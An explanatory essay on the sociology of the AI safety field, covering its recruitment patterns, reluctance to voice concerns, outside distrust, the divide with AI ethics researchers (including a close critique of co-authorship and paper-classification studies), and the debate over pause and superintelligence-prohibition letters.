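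Recruiting through acquaintances also tends to bring in people similar to those already in the field. *Now what?*, a forum post for newcomers to field-building, describes a popular argument that someone who brings in "two other people like me" has doubled their impact. The post calls this a pyramid scheme, because if everyone recruited, no one would do the research. "Like me" may mean only "as useful as me", but people mostly know others of similar background, so a field that grows this way can become much larger without becoming more varied.

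Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (2026) cites a survey in which women were more than twice as concerned about AI as men, yet few women work in the field, particularly in technical roles. If fear largely determined who joined, one would expect more women than men. Training, money and personal contacts probably matter more. The article suggests that the field's preference for abstract future problems may also put women off, which is plausible but untested.

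### Which evidence counts

A close-knit field may also undervalue evidence that its members don't know how to produce. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) examined this for research with human subjects, such as experiments, interviews and fieldwork. They surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17 of them. Thirty-two of those surveyed did mainly technical work, 26 did sociotechnical work (on how technology and society interact), 25 worked on governance and ten on normative questions. Most came from the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, and over 90% were in North America or Europe.

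Researchers in every discipline thought they should do more work with human subjects than they did, but they differed in how much they valued it. Participants rated the usefulness of different methods for studying four risks. When a risk was both serious and current, sociotechnical researchers rated methods involving people 0.74 points more useful than methods such as automated tests. This advantage was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers, and it shrank by a further 0.33 points for future risks. For a serious future risk such as human extinction, the statistical model therefore implies that technical researchers see almost no difference in usefulness between the two kinds of method. That isn't necessarily prejudice, since experiments with human subjects can't reproduce human extinction.

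Participants also rated how much various obstacles had affected them, from 0 (not at all) to 4 (a great deal).

| Obstacle to research with human subjects | Technical researchers | All researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of time | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Lack of collaborators | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Uncertainty about the methods | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 1.3 |
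| Effect on career | 0.8 | 0.9 |

Practical obstacles shape research choices before fear or group loyalty does. One interviewee could not run a study with an estimated cost of $300,000 after losing a grant, while another put the cost of a computational paper at under $1,000. With a difference that large, researchers would avoid human subjects even if everyone admired the work. Technical researchers reported less collaboration with other disciplines than sociotechnical and governance researchers. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines this divide through published papers. But 77 of the 93 participants identified with more than one research area, so most of them don't see themselves as members of a single camp.

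The interviews suggest that group standards matter a lot to some individuals, even though the average rating for career effects was low. One doctoral student, whose supervisor cared only about technical progress, had decided to slip in questions the student thought important while making the work look like an ordinary AI thesis. Another researcher avoided human studies because colleagues might dismiss them as "'woman' research". These are individual cases, and the interview volunteers were probably more interested in human research than most. Bo and colleagues, who all do such research themselves, believe that their sample contains too few of its opponents. If so, the real divide is wider than the one they measured.

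### Keeping quiet

A student who disguises the topic of a thesis may get the work done, but colleagues will underestimate how many people share an interest in it. In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), Andrew Critch and David Krueger worried about a larger version of this problem, "discourse impairment," in which people fail to assess and address existential risks from AI together because they have trouble talking about them.

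They describe several ways it could happen. Too many false alarms could teach people to ignore warnings. The subject could become tied to political ideologies, or seem frivolous because it reminds people of science fiction. Researchers might also stop sharing ideas they consider too dangerous to spread. They also draw a comparison with climate science, where other scholars have argued that scientists may understate their estimates for fear of seeming alarmist and damaging their reputations, and that such pressures may even influence which problems they study.

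Suppose six of ten engineers on a team privately think their product is dangerous, but each expects the others to laugh. All ten stay silent, and each of the six takes the silence to mean that the others are unworried. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. The team then acts as if most of its members were confident. The same thing can happen in an organisation founded to prevent catastrophe, where someone who has come to think the danger is exaggerated may keep quiet for fear of losing friends as well as a job. Colleagues will then overestimate how much they agree.

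The usual advice to sound less alarming could prevent the false alarms that Critch and Krueger worry about, but if researchers already understate their fears, it would make them even more reticent. Critch and Krueger suggest instead finding out whether AI researchers feel comfortable sharing their honest views with each other and the public.

Some researchers have material reasons to stay silent. *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), a survey of objections to worrying about AI, records the suggestion that raising the subject could endanger research funding and lead to regulation. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, legal and communications staff searched papers for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to be allowed to publish. Company policies like this can keep concerns out of view, as can embarrassment among peers.

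People may also overestimate the penalty for speaking out. In *Sam's Shortform*, Sam, who started a local group of the PauseAI campaign in Phoenix, recalls being terrified of handing out leaflets and expecting ridicule, but almost everyone was nice. This is only weak reassurance for people inside a lab, because strangers in the street have no say over a researcher's next job.

Members do criticise the field when someone asks them to. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) interviewed experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and told them to give their own opinions rather than defer to others. One question was what mistakes the AI safety community had made. According to Transformer, the 17 experts complained most about overly theoretical arguments and insularity. So insiders had noticed the problem by then but lacked a reason or a way to fix it.

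### How the field looks from outside

In *Towards more cooperative AI safety strategies* (2024), Richard Ngo, then at OpenAI, argued that the field's methods make outsiders distrust it even when its members mean well. He called the AI safety community "structurally power-seeking", meaning that it tends to do things that greatly increase its power. It raises large sums, seeks influence in governments and companies, tries to determine which values AI systems have, favours people who share its concerns when hiring and making grants, opposes the release of some research and models, and recruits students. Ngo didn't consider this selfish or necessarily mistaken, since nobody gets much done without some power. But he thought the community sought power more than most advocacy groups do because it focused on results, felt an urgent responsibility and concentrated on elites who thought alike.

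Ngo added that outsiders can't know people's motives, and that someone who wants power for good reasons acts much like someone who simply wants power. People therefore tend to judge a policy by who would gain from it. He thought this was sensible, because arguments are often excuses for seeking power. His examples of the resulting backlash were conspiratorial journalism, anger at billionaire funding and at companies that kept their models closed, the question of "whose values" AI would follow, and the rise of an accelerationist movement devoted to open-source AI. He expected the struggles for power to become harder as AI became more valuable, because people far more skilled at winning them would join in.

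Ngo thinks fear makes this worse, because someone who feels personally responsible for ensuring that AI goes well will try to control anyone who might spoil the plan. Those people resist, which increases the fear and leads to more attempts at control. This is the most specific account so far of how fear and division might feed each other, but Ngo argues from examples and did not measure any of the steps.

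Ngo recommended work that outsiders can more easily accept as legitimate, such as informing the public and preventing any group from gaining too much power over AI. He also advised the field to care less about whether officials already worry about AI and more about whether they are competent, because the danger will become more obvious as AI advances. Above all, he wanted people to make contributions that would help if others cooperated, instead of trying to guarantee a good outcome.

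Some readers replied to Ngo that the field should get better at power struggles instead of avoiding them. Others doubted that competence is separate from concern, since an AI expert who dismisses the danger may be showing poor judgement. Ngo answered that worried people often lack a different skill, because those who are good at taking abstract ideas seriously are seldom good at acting in confusing, fast-moving situations.

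A later reviewer thought that Ngo had greatly underestimated how hard it would be to avoid polarisation. The reviewer argued that partisan sorting in the United States has gone so far that any prominent issue will divide people unless the electoral system changes. Campaigners need prominence to pass laws, so they can't avoid polarisation by behaving more modestly. This is a strong objection to Ngo's advice as a plan for legislation, but a weaker one when the field is dealing with academics or company engineers, who can work together without winning an election.

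Ngo's examples of backlash also have simpler explanations. Open-source developers lose something when a company keeps its model closed, and they would object whatever they thought of its motives. But his forecast of better-equipped opponents has held up well. By 2026 Leading the Future, a political fund backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. Still, a profitable industry facing regulation would probably do this even if AI safety groups had always acted with restraint.

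### A popular movement or a small expert field?

*The AI safety movement needs normies* argues for letting more people into the field, the obvious remedy if closeness makes it narrow in its thinking and distrusted. In March 2026 a protest outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco, a city with a long tradition of protest, drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, nearly all of them white and most of them men. Yet many Americans dislike the direction AI is taking. Alex McCoy of Humans First, an advocacy group, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI in any case and listen to organised voters. Without such allies, the field can't match the industry's money. McCoy and others would therefore start with concerns about jobs, surveillance and children, and present loss of control over AI as a further consequence of letting a few companies do as they please.

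Parts of the field have already moved toward public outreach. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute long treated mass persuasion as a distraction, but Soares has toured with his book and spoke at the March protest, and he and Yudkowsky met Sanders in February. The eight-week Frame Fellowship trains video creators on YouTube, TikTok and Instagram to explain AI safety to audiences that researchers don't reach.

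The commentator Anton Leicht defends a smaller, expert field. He told Transformer that a movement that tried to satisfy everyone would end up dropping existential risk, because the demands that draw crowds, such as a ban on new data centres, may be poor policy and do little to reduce that risk. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could damage both. He concedes that insiders and everyone else are far apart in their understanding, and that he has no solution.

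Early members of the field avoided publicity because they feared it would set off a race to build superintelligence. The fear had some basis, since *Superintelligence*, the 2014 bestseller that made their worries famous, helped inspire the founding of OpenAI. It is a much weaker reason for caution now that companies are openly competing to build such systems.

Leicht's worry about dilution is harder to dismiss. Trippenbach and colleagues found that people put extinction at the bottom of a list of reasons to act on AI, so a movement that followed its members' priorities would rarely address it. But the same finding makes it doubtful that concern about extinction alone can get laws passed. Which side is right depends largely on whether legislators will act on expert advice when few voters demand it. If they will, a popular movement risks a great deal for little gain. Otherwise, the experts'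 credibility is of limited use.

A larger movement is also harder to control. In April 2026 someone threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and police arrested a 20-year-old who had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server. PauseAI condemned the attack. Transformer argues that political organising gives angry people a better alternative to violence. It also points out that decades of climate activism have not led to the violence against oil executives that one might expect if talk of catastrophe reliably radicalised people. This comparison is reassuring but limited, because climate campaigners rarely say that everyone may be dead within a few years.

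Experts could leave campaigning to separate organisations, but outsiders may not distinguish between the two. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, hired the campaigner John Sherman as head of public engagement. Clips then surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the wording and had meant that the public would want the labs shut. The Center parted ways with him a little over two weeks after hiring him.

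## Why do AI safety and AI ethics researchers rarely work together?

AI ethics researchers study harms that AI already causes, such as bias. Like AI safety researchers, they distrust the assurances of AI companies and often support the same regulations, but the two groups rarely write papers together. In their research they mostly ignore each other, and differences in training and publishing could produce much of that distance even without the dislike that their public quarrels suggest.

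### The complaints on each side

The dispute drew wide attention in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Over 30,000 people signed it. Some of the most heartfelt criticism came from ethics researchers, who also wanted to restrain the companies but thought the letter focused too much on speculative dangers. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2023) collects both sides' grievances, largely from newspapers, blogs and social media.

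Ethics researchers mainly complain that speculative risks take attention and money from people whom AI is already harming. An essay in Scientific American lists wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft by management software and discrimination in housing and health care as examples of this harm. Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), of the Oxford Internet Institute, warned against science fiction presented as science. Ethics researchers also resent how successfully the safety side has recruited students and placed sympathisers in influential positions. Some ethics researchers had suffered professionally for criticising algorithms, often at companies that now invest in safety or at least claim to care about it.

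Ethics researchers also argue that talk of extinction helps AI companies because it makes the technology sound powerful, which attracts investors, and can lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow. Bristow and colleagues note that this could be true whether or not the danger is real. Some ethics researchers therefore want safety researchers to acknowledge this benefit, which they could do without changing their minds about the danger.

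*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023) raises a different objection, about consistency. It responds to a May 2023 statement in which industry leaders and researchers called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It argues that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should have shut down their data centres at once. This is a fair challenge to anyone who claims the danger is immediate, but a signatory who expects it in ten years can reply that precautions also take years to develop.

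Safety researchers complain that ethics researchers dismiss a serious danger without good arguments. They object when critics call their concerns a fetish or a religion. They also object when critics call language models "spicy autocorrect", because this ignores what later systems might do. They say that if AI could escape human control, working only on biased algorithms is like rearranging the deck chairs on the Titanic.

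Safety researchers also find ethics critiques hard to turn into engineering, because an engineer can't tell from a demand for justice which part of a model to change. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* calls this complaint the "scoping argument". It is true of some ethics research, but much of the rest is highly technical, including mathematical work on when making a system fairer makes it less accurate. And a critic who says the police should not use facial recognition at all has made a clear recommendation, even though no engineer can carry it out by adjusting the software.

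### The *Nature* editorial and Huw Price's reply

In June 2023 the *Nature* editorial "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today" took the ethics side. It called stories about existential risk fearmongering, compared them to a magician's sleight of hand and suggested that they helped technology firms attract investment and avoid regulation. The philosopher Huw Price objected that the editors had missed a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it (Price, 2024, *Big bang, low bar*).

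Price's main example is the space shuttle Challenger. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied seals for its booster rockets warned that freezing weather could make them fail. NASA officials were scornful, the company's managers overruled their engineers, and the shuttle exploded after launch, killing all seven people aboard. NASA's managers said they had been aiming for a risk of one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated the actual risk at about one in 100. Price thinks a technology that might kill eight billion people should meet a much higher standard. He suggests commercial aviation's rate of roughly one serious accident in ten million flights as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk.

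The two sides have different burdens of proof, because dismissing the danger requires extreme confidence that it is negligible, while investigating it requires only a modest reason for concern. Price accepts that both sides include major scientists, but he doubts that the dismissive ones have allowed for the possibility that they are wrong. He also doubts that a journal's editors had the expertise to settle the matter.

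Taken too far, this principle would let anyone block anything by describing a terrible enough outcome. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after an imaginary thief who promises his victim a reward so large that even a tiny chance of getting it seems to justify handing over a wallet. Price answers that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny, and the 5% median among AI researchers in 2023 supports him. But his answer depends on those estimates being at least somewhat informative, which many ethics researchers deny.

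Price makes a good case that the editors should not have dismissed the danger. He offers less on their other complaint, which was about how money and attention are divided. A funder could accept his principle and still conclude that enough people already work on extinction risk, or that their work does little to reduce it. Price also had a stake in the question. He wrote an earlier draft, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), with Matthew Connelly, and both had ties to Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

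Price recommends studying both kinds of risk together, partly because early decisions about a technology limit what people can do about it later. *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, a Time article by the AI safety researchers Brauner and Chan (2023), also urges readers to discuss present harms. Ordinary readers seem able to care about both, since Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that extinction headlines reduced concern about present harms. Funders and legislators may find this harder, and safety and ethics researchers disagree about how much they compete for the same money.

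### How separate are the co-authors?

Researchers can measure the divide between AI safety and AI ethics by looking at who writes papers together. One measure is homophily, the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose three safety researchers have all written papers with one another, and so have three ethics researchers. One of the safety researchers has also written a paper with one of the ethics researchers. Six of the seven links join people in the same group, so homophily is 86%. If they had chosen co-authors at random, it would be about 40%, because six of the 15 possible pairs are in the same group.

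Now add Gita, who works on both subjects and has written papers with Anna, Ben, Dev and Ema. Homophily then depends on how we count her:

| How we count Gita | Links within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|
| Leave her out | 6 of 7 | 86% |
| Put her in a third group | 6 of 11 | 55% |
| Call her a safety researcher | 8 of 11 | 73% |

Roytburg and Miller applied this measure to papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched 102,329 papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then used a language model to remove irrelevant matches, which left 6,442 papers. They labeled papers that matched only safety keywords "pure safety", those that matched only ethics keywords "pure ethics", and the rest "mixed". They sorted authors into the same three categories by combining the scores of their papers, and built the network from the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. Homophily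 was 83.1%, while random pairing between two groups of these sizes would produce roughly 51%.

Roytburg and Miller say that over four in five collaborations take place between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. That can't be right, because 51% of the authors in the network worked on both. Counting these authors differently could change the result a great deal, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they counted them.

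According to the published figures, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' collaborations were with other ethics researchers. So for every 100 collaborations between the groups, there were about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 collaborations internal, which matches the reported 83.1%, so the reported figure must cover only these two groups.

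Roytburg and Miller can't have left out the mixed authors either. If Carla had written only pure safety papers and Dev only pure ethics papers, their joint paper would have to be both at once, which is impossible. A network of only pure authors would therefore have no links between the groups, and homophily would be 100%. Most likely, Roytburg and Miller assigned each mixed author to whichever side their papers leaned towards. In that case, many of the "internal" links join people who have worked on both subjects.

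Using papers to label their authors also makes co-authors look more alike than they are. Suppose two people have written two papers each, including a joint one about stopping chatbots from giving dangerous advice. Half of each person's score comes from the same paper, so they will probably get the same label whatever their other papers are about. To test whether their result could be due to chance, Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels among authors at random. Shuffling breaks the connection between co-authors' labels, so the test can't measure how much of the homophily comes from shared papers. A better method would label each co-author using only the papers they wrote without the other. Until someone tries this, 83.1% is best treated as a probable overestimate.

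One problem with the 51% figure is that people with more papers have more chances to count as mixed, since a single mixed paper is enough to change an author's label. Only 9.5% of the papers were mixed, as were only 18.3% of all 20,690 authors, most of whom had just one paper. The keywords are also broad. The safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "explainability", so a study of racial bias could count as mixed because its abstract mentions validation. On 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords had a false-positive rate of 41% and the ethics keywords 56%. The language model then removed papers that were about neither subject, but Roytburg and Miller still used the keywords to decide which side the remaining papers were on.

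Their other well-known result, as stated in the paper's abstract, is that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the two groups, but the table behind this claim is about authors. The 5% of authors with the most co-authors appeared on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels, the figure was still 86.4%. Such authors connect almost everybody in a research network, so the result shows very little about the divide between safety and ethics.

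The evidence also doesn't show that the connections are unusually fragile. Removing the 200 best-connected authors cut the figure from 88.1% to 50.8%, but it fell just as steeply with shuffled labels, from 86.4% to 47.5%.

The chains also show that the groups are closer than the homophily figure suggests. Within five links, 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs could reach each other, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance. But only 15.0% of ethics pairs could do so, compared with 23.6% of safety pairs. An ethics researcher is typically about as far from another ethics researcher as from a safety researcher. After seven links, the difference between within-group and cross-group pairs was no longer statistically significant. Researchers do seem to prefer co-authors from their own side, but the network is not split into two separate halves.

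### Silence is commoner than attack

Co-authorship can't show what the two sides write about each other. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined this in 3,555 papers. Half came from the two main AI ethics conferences and half from a collection of safety research, including work by 35 organisations. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh distinguish four ways in which researchers can deal with the tension between the fields:

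- Radical confrontation means trying to discredit the other side.
- Disengagement means refusing to deal with the substance of the disagreement.
- Compartmentalised coexistence means pursuing separate agendas while acknowledging the other side only in words.
- Critical bridging means setting out the disagreements openly while looking for problems to work on together.

To sort the papers, they had GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI language model, read each one and score it from 1 to 4 on engagement and integration. Engagement measures how directly a paper discusses the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it combines the concerns of both fields. A score of 3 or 4 counts as high. The model classified 3,536 papers. The other 19 had no full text online.

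| Mode | Engagement | Integration | All papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.2% | 2.1% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Disengagement accounts for 95.4% of the papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define it as a deliberate refusal, but a paper gets low scores just for staying on its own subject. An engineer who tests whether a robot can recognise unusual objects has no particular reason to discuss hiring discrimination. Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never referred to the other field. The study also doesn't compare these results with other neighbouring fields, such as computer vision and language processing, whose researchers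 may ignore one another just as often.

The label "radical confrontation" is also harsh, because a paper with a high engagement score and a low integration score might politely argue that the other field is mistaken. One of the examples argues that fears of losing control assume AI systems work better than they often do. A safety researcher could answer that substantive criticism, so probably fewer than 32 papers try to discredit the other side.

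The language model's judgement is another source of error. The two researchers checked 272 papers, including every paper the model had at first placed in one of the three rare modes and 100 it had classed as disengaged. Their agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), was only 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. They then read the model's explanations and changed their own scores where they found its reasoning convincing, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These later figures are weaker evidence that the model was accurate, because the researchers' scores were no longer independent of the model's.

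Errors of this size matter much more for comparing 59 papers with 72 than for the overall result. Even if the model had found only half of the papers in the rare modes, disengagement would still account for more than 90%.

Confrontation was over four times as common among ethics papers, while safety papers more often tried to combine the two fields' concerns. This fits a complaint by some safety advocates in 2023 that most of the hostility on Twitter came from the ethics side. But the comparison rests on only 26 confrontational ethics papers and six confrontational safety papers. Safety researchers also have less need to attack a field if they can leave it out. Bristow and colleagues report that some safety researchers dismissed ethics concerns as "pet issues" and gloated about their own press coverage.

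Outright rejection was unusual even among papers that discussed both fields. In an analysis of the 163 papers in the three rare modes, another OpenAI model recorded each paper's stance on particular risks and remedies. About 71% of the 1,254 stances were endorsements, 26% were qualified, and barely 1% were rejections. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not check the model's judgements independently. If those judgements are roughly right, disagreement in these papers is more about priorities and conditions than about whether the other side's risks exist.

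Public debate may be much more hostile. The study left out social media and the forums where safety researchers discuss much of their work, and an editorial in *Nature* reaches far more readers than a conference paper. Bristow and colleagues think both the press and social media exaggerate the conflict. They also withheld some of their references to protect individuals, which suggests people had reason to fear being drawn into the conflict. The same person may publish courteous research and post insults online, so we can't judge how researchers feel about each other by counting papers.

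### Do opinions about AI fall into two camps?

Bristow and colleagues argue that most people don't belong to one side of an "ethics versus safety" dispute, but that believing they do could make it true. They worry about sorting, the bundling of separate opinions into packages. When opinions are less sorted, more people can act as "surprising validators", such as an ethics researcher who publicly agrees that some fears about advanced AI are reasonable. Listeners on the ethics side may take this more seriously because it comes from one of their own. Less sorting also means that any majority will include some people who are in the minority on another question, which makes it harder for one bloc to ignore everyone else.

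*Views on AI Aren't Binary — They're Plural (Extended Abstract)*, the short version presented at a 2024 conference, promises empirical evidence for this diversity of views, but the evidence in the full paper is rather thin. The full paper lists questions on which people disagree, such as whether freely available models are dangerous and whether AI companies have too much power, and names groups that fit neither stereotype, including open-source developers and security professionals. It also reproduces four diagrams in which other people tried to map the debate. This shows that many combinations of opinions are possible, but not how many people hold each one, which determines whether a population is sorted.

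*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found two clusters of beliefs. Some experts see AI as a tool that people can control, much like other software. Others see future AI as more like a new species that may develop a drive to preserve itself. The first group was less familiar with AI safety research. Reading the research may persuade people, or people who are already worried may be more likely to read it.

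Beliefs can be strongly correlated without dividing people into two groups. Height and weight are correlated, but most people are neither tall and heavy nor short and light. The clusters also concern beliefs about what AI is, while ethics and safety researchers disagree largely about which harms deserve priority. An expert could see AI as a controllable tool and still work on safety because criminals might misuse it.

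Even on loss of control, people hold more than two positions. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) records that some experts consider such scenarios implausible, some consider them likely, and others consider them improbable but severe enough to deserve attention. The last position is close to Price's, and someone who holds it can support safety research without predicting disaster.

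The ethics side is not united either. *Competing narratives in AI ethics* (Watson, Mökander and Floridi, 2024) describes a field pulled between people who expect better technology to fix society's defects and people who stress the unacceptable risks of AI. Most of the researchers whom Bo and colleagues surveyed identified with more than one area. On present evidence, beliefs about whether AI might escape control tend to go together, but nobody has shown that they correlate with people's other opinions about AI.

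### What keeps researchers apart?

Hostility could explain why so few people work across the divide, but so could several more ordinary causes. For example, the two sides publish in different places. Ethics researchers have two large conferences, while Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to safety. Safety researchers use general machine-learning conferences, preprints and blogs. A student on one side may therefore never meet people on the other at the age when many researchers find their long-term co-authors.

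Different training is another reason the two groups rarely work together. Ethics research draws on the social study of science, critical theory and work on algorithmic fairness, while safety research draws on computer science and control theory. Even when they study the same topic, such as how to explain an AI system's decisions, they often ask different questions. An ethics researcher may want to know whether someone who is refused a loan gets an explanation they can act on, while a safety researcher may want to find the part of a model that produces deception. Each would need to learn a lot before contributing to the other's project.

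The papers support this explanation. About a fifth of the disengaged papers dealt with making systems robust to errors and attacks, but none of the 59 bridging papers or 32 confrontational ones did. Around a third of both the bridging and the confrontational papers addressed how to decide which values an AI system should follow. When a safety researcher trains a model on human preferences, for example, an ethics researcher can reasonably ask whose preferences they are. The two sides thus engage most often on questions where each has something to tell the other, and they also argue about those questions. Hostility alone doesn't obviously explain why there is so little cooperation or conflict on technical topics.

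Funding may help explain the divide, but none of these studies measured it. Ethics researchers believe that safety gets more than its fair share of funding, and some safety researchers dispute this. Roytburg and Miller attribute the divide to separate funding streams, conferences and departments, but their data don't cover funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh suggest that funding, lobbying and differences between the communities may be the main causes of confrontation, but leave that question to future research.

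Some of the distance also reflects honest disagreement. Bristow and colleagues think the deepest difference is over how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. Someone who considers this practically impossible has no reason to work on preventing it, even if they are friendly with people who do. The two sides also tend to weigh harms differently, so they could agree on every fact about AI and still choose different projects. Safety researchers often want to protect the greatest number of people, including future generations, while ethics researchers give priority to people who are already worst off.

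The separation may itself cause hostility. Bristow and colleagues suggest that people who seldom talk to each other misunderstand each other more easily and become more resentful. Hostility could also cause the separation, since a researcher who thinks another field is worthless will probably not cite it. Researchers may therefore leave the other field out of a paper because they hold it in contempt or because they have no reason to mention it, and neither study provides a way to tell which.

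A better test would compare researchers who attend the same conferences, use similar methods and study the same topic. If they still avoided co-authors from the other side, group loyalty would become a more convincing explanation. Another test would check whether joint work became rarer after the open letter of March 2023, as it should have if hostility from the public quarrel drives people apart. Roytburg and Miller's data include papers from before and after the letter, but they analysed all the years together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that the language of safety papers has been growing more similar to that of ethics papers, though they warn that this may partly reflect the use of AI to write the papers.

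## Should people worried about AI cooperate with the companies or oppose them?

AI safety researchers also disagree about how to treat frontier AI companies, which train the most capable models. Some take jobs there, while others protest outside the offices. Both groups think advanced AI could lead to catastrophe, so they mostly disagree about tactics, especially whether insiders or outsiders are more likely to change what a company does. Nobody seems to have measured this directly. Research on other movements suggests that confrontation can win support for a cause's moderates, but also that extreme tactics reduce support for the groups that use them.

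### From a pause to a prohibition

Three public texts show how the two sides diverged. The first was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the letter that ethics researchers criticised for emphasising speculative dangers. The signatories wrote that AI labs were in an "out-of-control race" and called for a public and verifiable pause of at least six months, which governments should impose if the companies didn't agree quickly. Yet they also wanted the companies and independent experts to use the pause to write safety rules together. They cited OpenAI's own remark that developers might at some point have to limit the growth of computing power, and argued that this point had arrived.

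The letter collected 31,810 signatures. The Future of Life Institute's published list of prominent signatories includes Bengio, Musk and three DeepMind researchers, but not the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic. No pause followed, and Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, that July. Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the institute, told The Guardian (2023) that executives were locked in a "race to the bottom" and that he hadn't expected the letter to stop them. The institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) credits the letter with starting the global conversation about AI risk. This claim is hard to check because OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than four months before the letter, and many people were already talking about AI.

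Two months after the letter, the heads of all three companies, Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, did sign the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*. It is a single sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Other signatories included Hinton, Bengio, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben and Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who later co-wrote the study of how ethics and safety papers treat each other. The organisers wanted to make such worries easier to voice and to let experts see how many others shared them, which is the usual remedy for pluralistic ignorance. They got a broad coalition partly because the sentence committed nobody to anything, not even to stop building larger models.

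The third text called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only when scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025, again by the Future of Life Institute. The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The signatories came from a much wider range of backgrounds than in 2023 and included Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, evangelical leaders and a retired chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff. By the summer of 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures.

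The signatories don't all describe the text the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was not a ban "in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. Another signatory, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause sought in 2023. The institute also overstated its public support. Tegmark said that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence, but the institute's poll found only that 5% supported the current unregulated development. The others may include people with no opinion and people who would accept a race under some rules. The more relevant figure is the 64% who thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

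### Tegmark's two camps

Tegmark (2025) believes the 2025 statement revealed a division that the 2023 statement had hidden. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?*, he divides people who consider themselves part of the AI safety community into two camps. Camp A wants to "race to superintelligence safely". Its members think someone will build superintelligence anyway, because of capitalism, weak regulation or China, so it should be their own company or country. Camp B wants nobody to race, because the result could be uncontrollable, tyrannical or fatal. According to Tegmark, Camp A tends to favour voluntary commitments, while Camp B favours binding standards like those a medicine must meet before anyone can sell it.

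Tegmark's main evidence is that he invited the heads of all the American frontier AI companies to sign the 2025 statement, and none did. He doesn't think a person's employer determines their position, though. Someone at a leading company told him he would have signed but feared for his career. Tegmark therefore invited employees to tell him privately that they would sign if, say, ten colleagues did. If 11 employees make that promise, each one's condition is met and their names can appear together, so nobody has to go first.

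Refusing to sign is poor evidence of membership in Camp A, because two readers who replied had refused for reasons other than a wish to race. One, an OpenAI employee, said that superintelligence has no agreed definition and that a ban might drive development into secrecy. The employee also told colleagues that signing was safe, since as far as they knew, no one at the company had faced pushback for supporting SB 1047, a California AI safety bill. Another reader answered that staff might still worry about the future. The second person who refused had signed in 2023 and would gladly have signed a text with only the safety condition, but objected to requiring public support because people had also opposed smallpox vaccination and seat belts.

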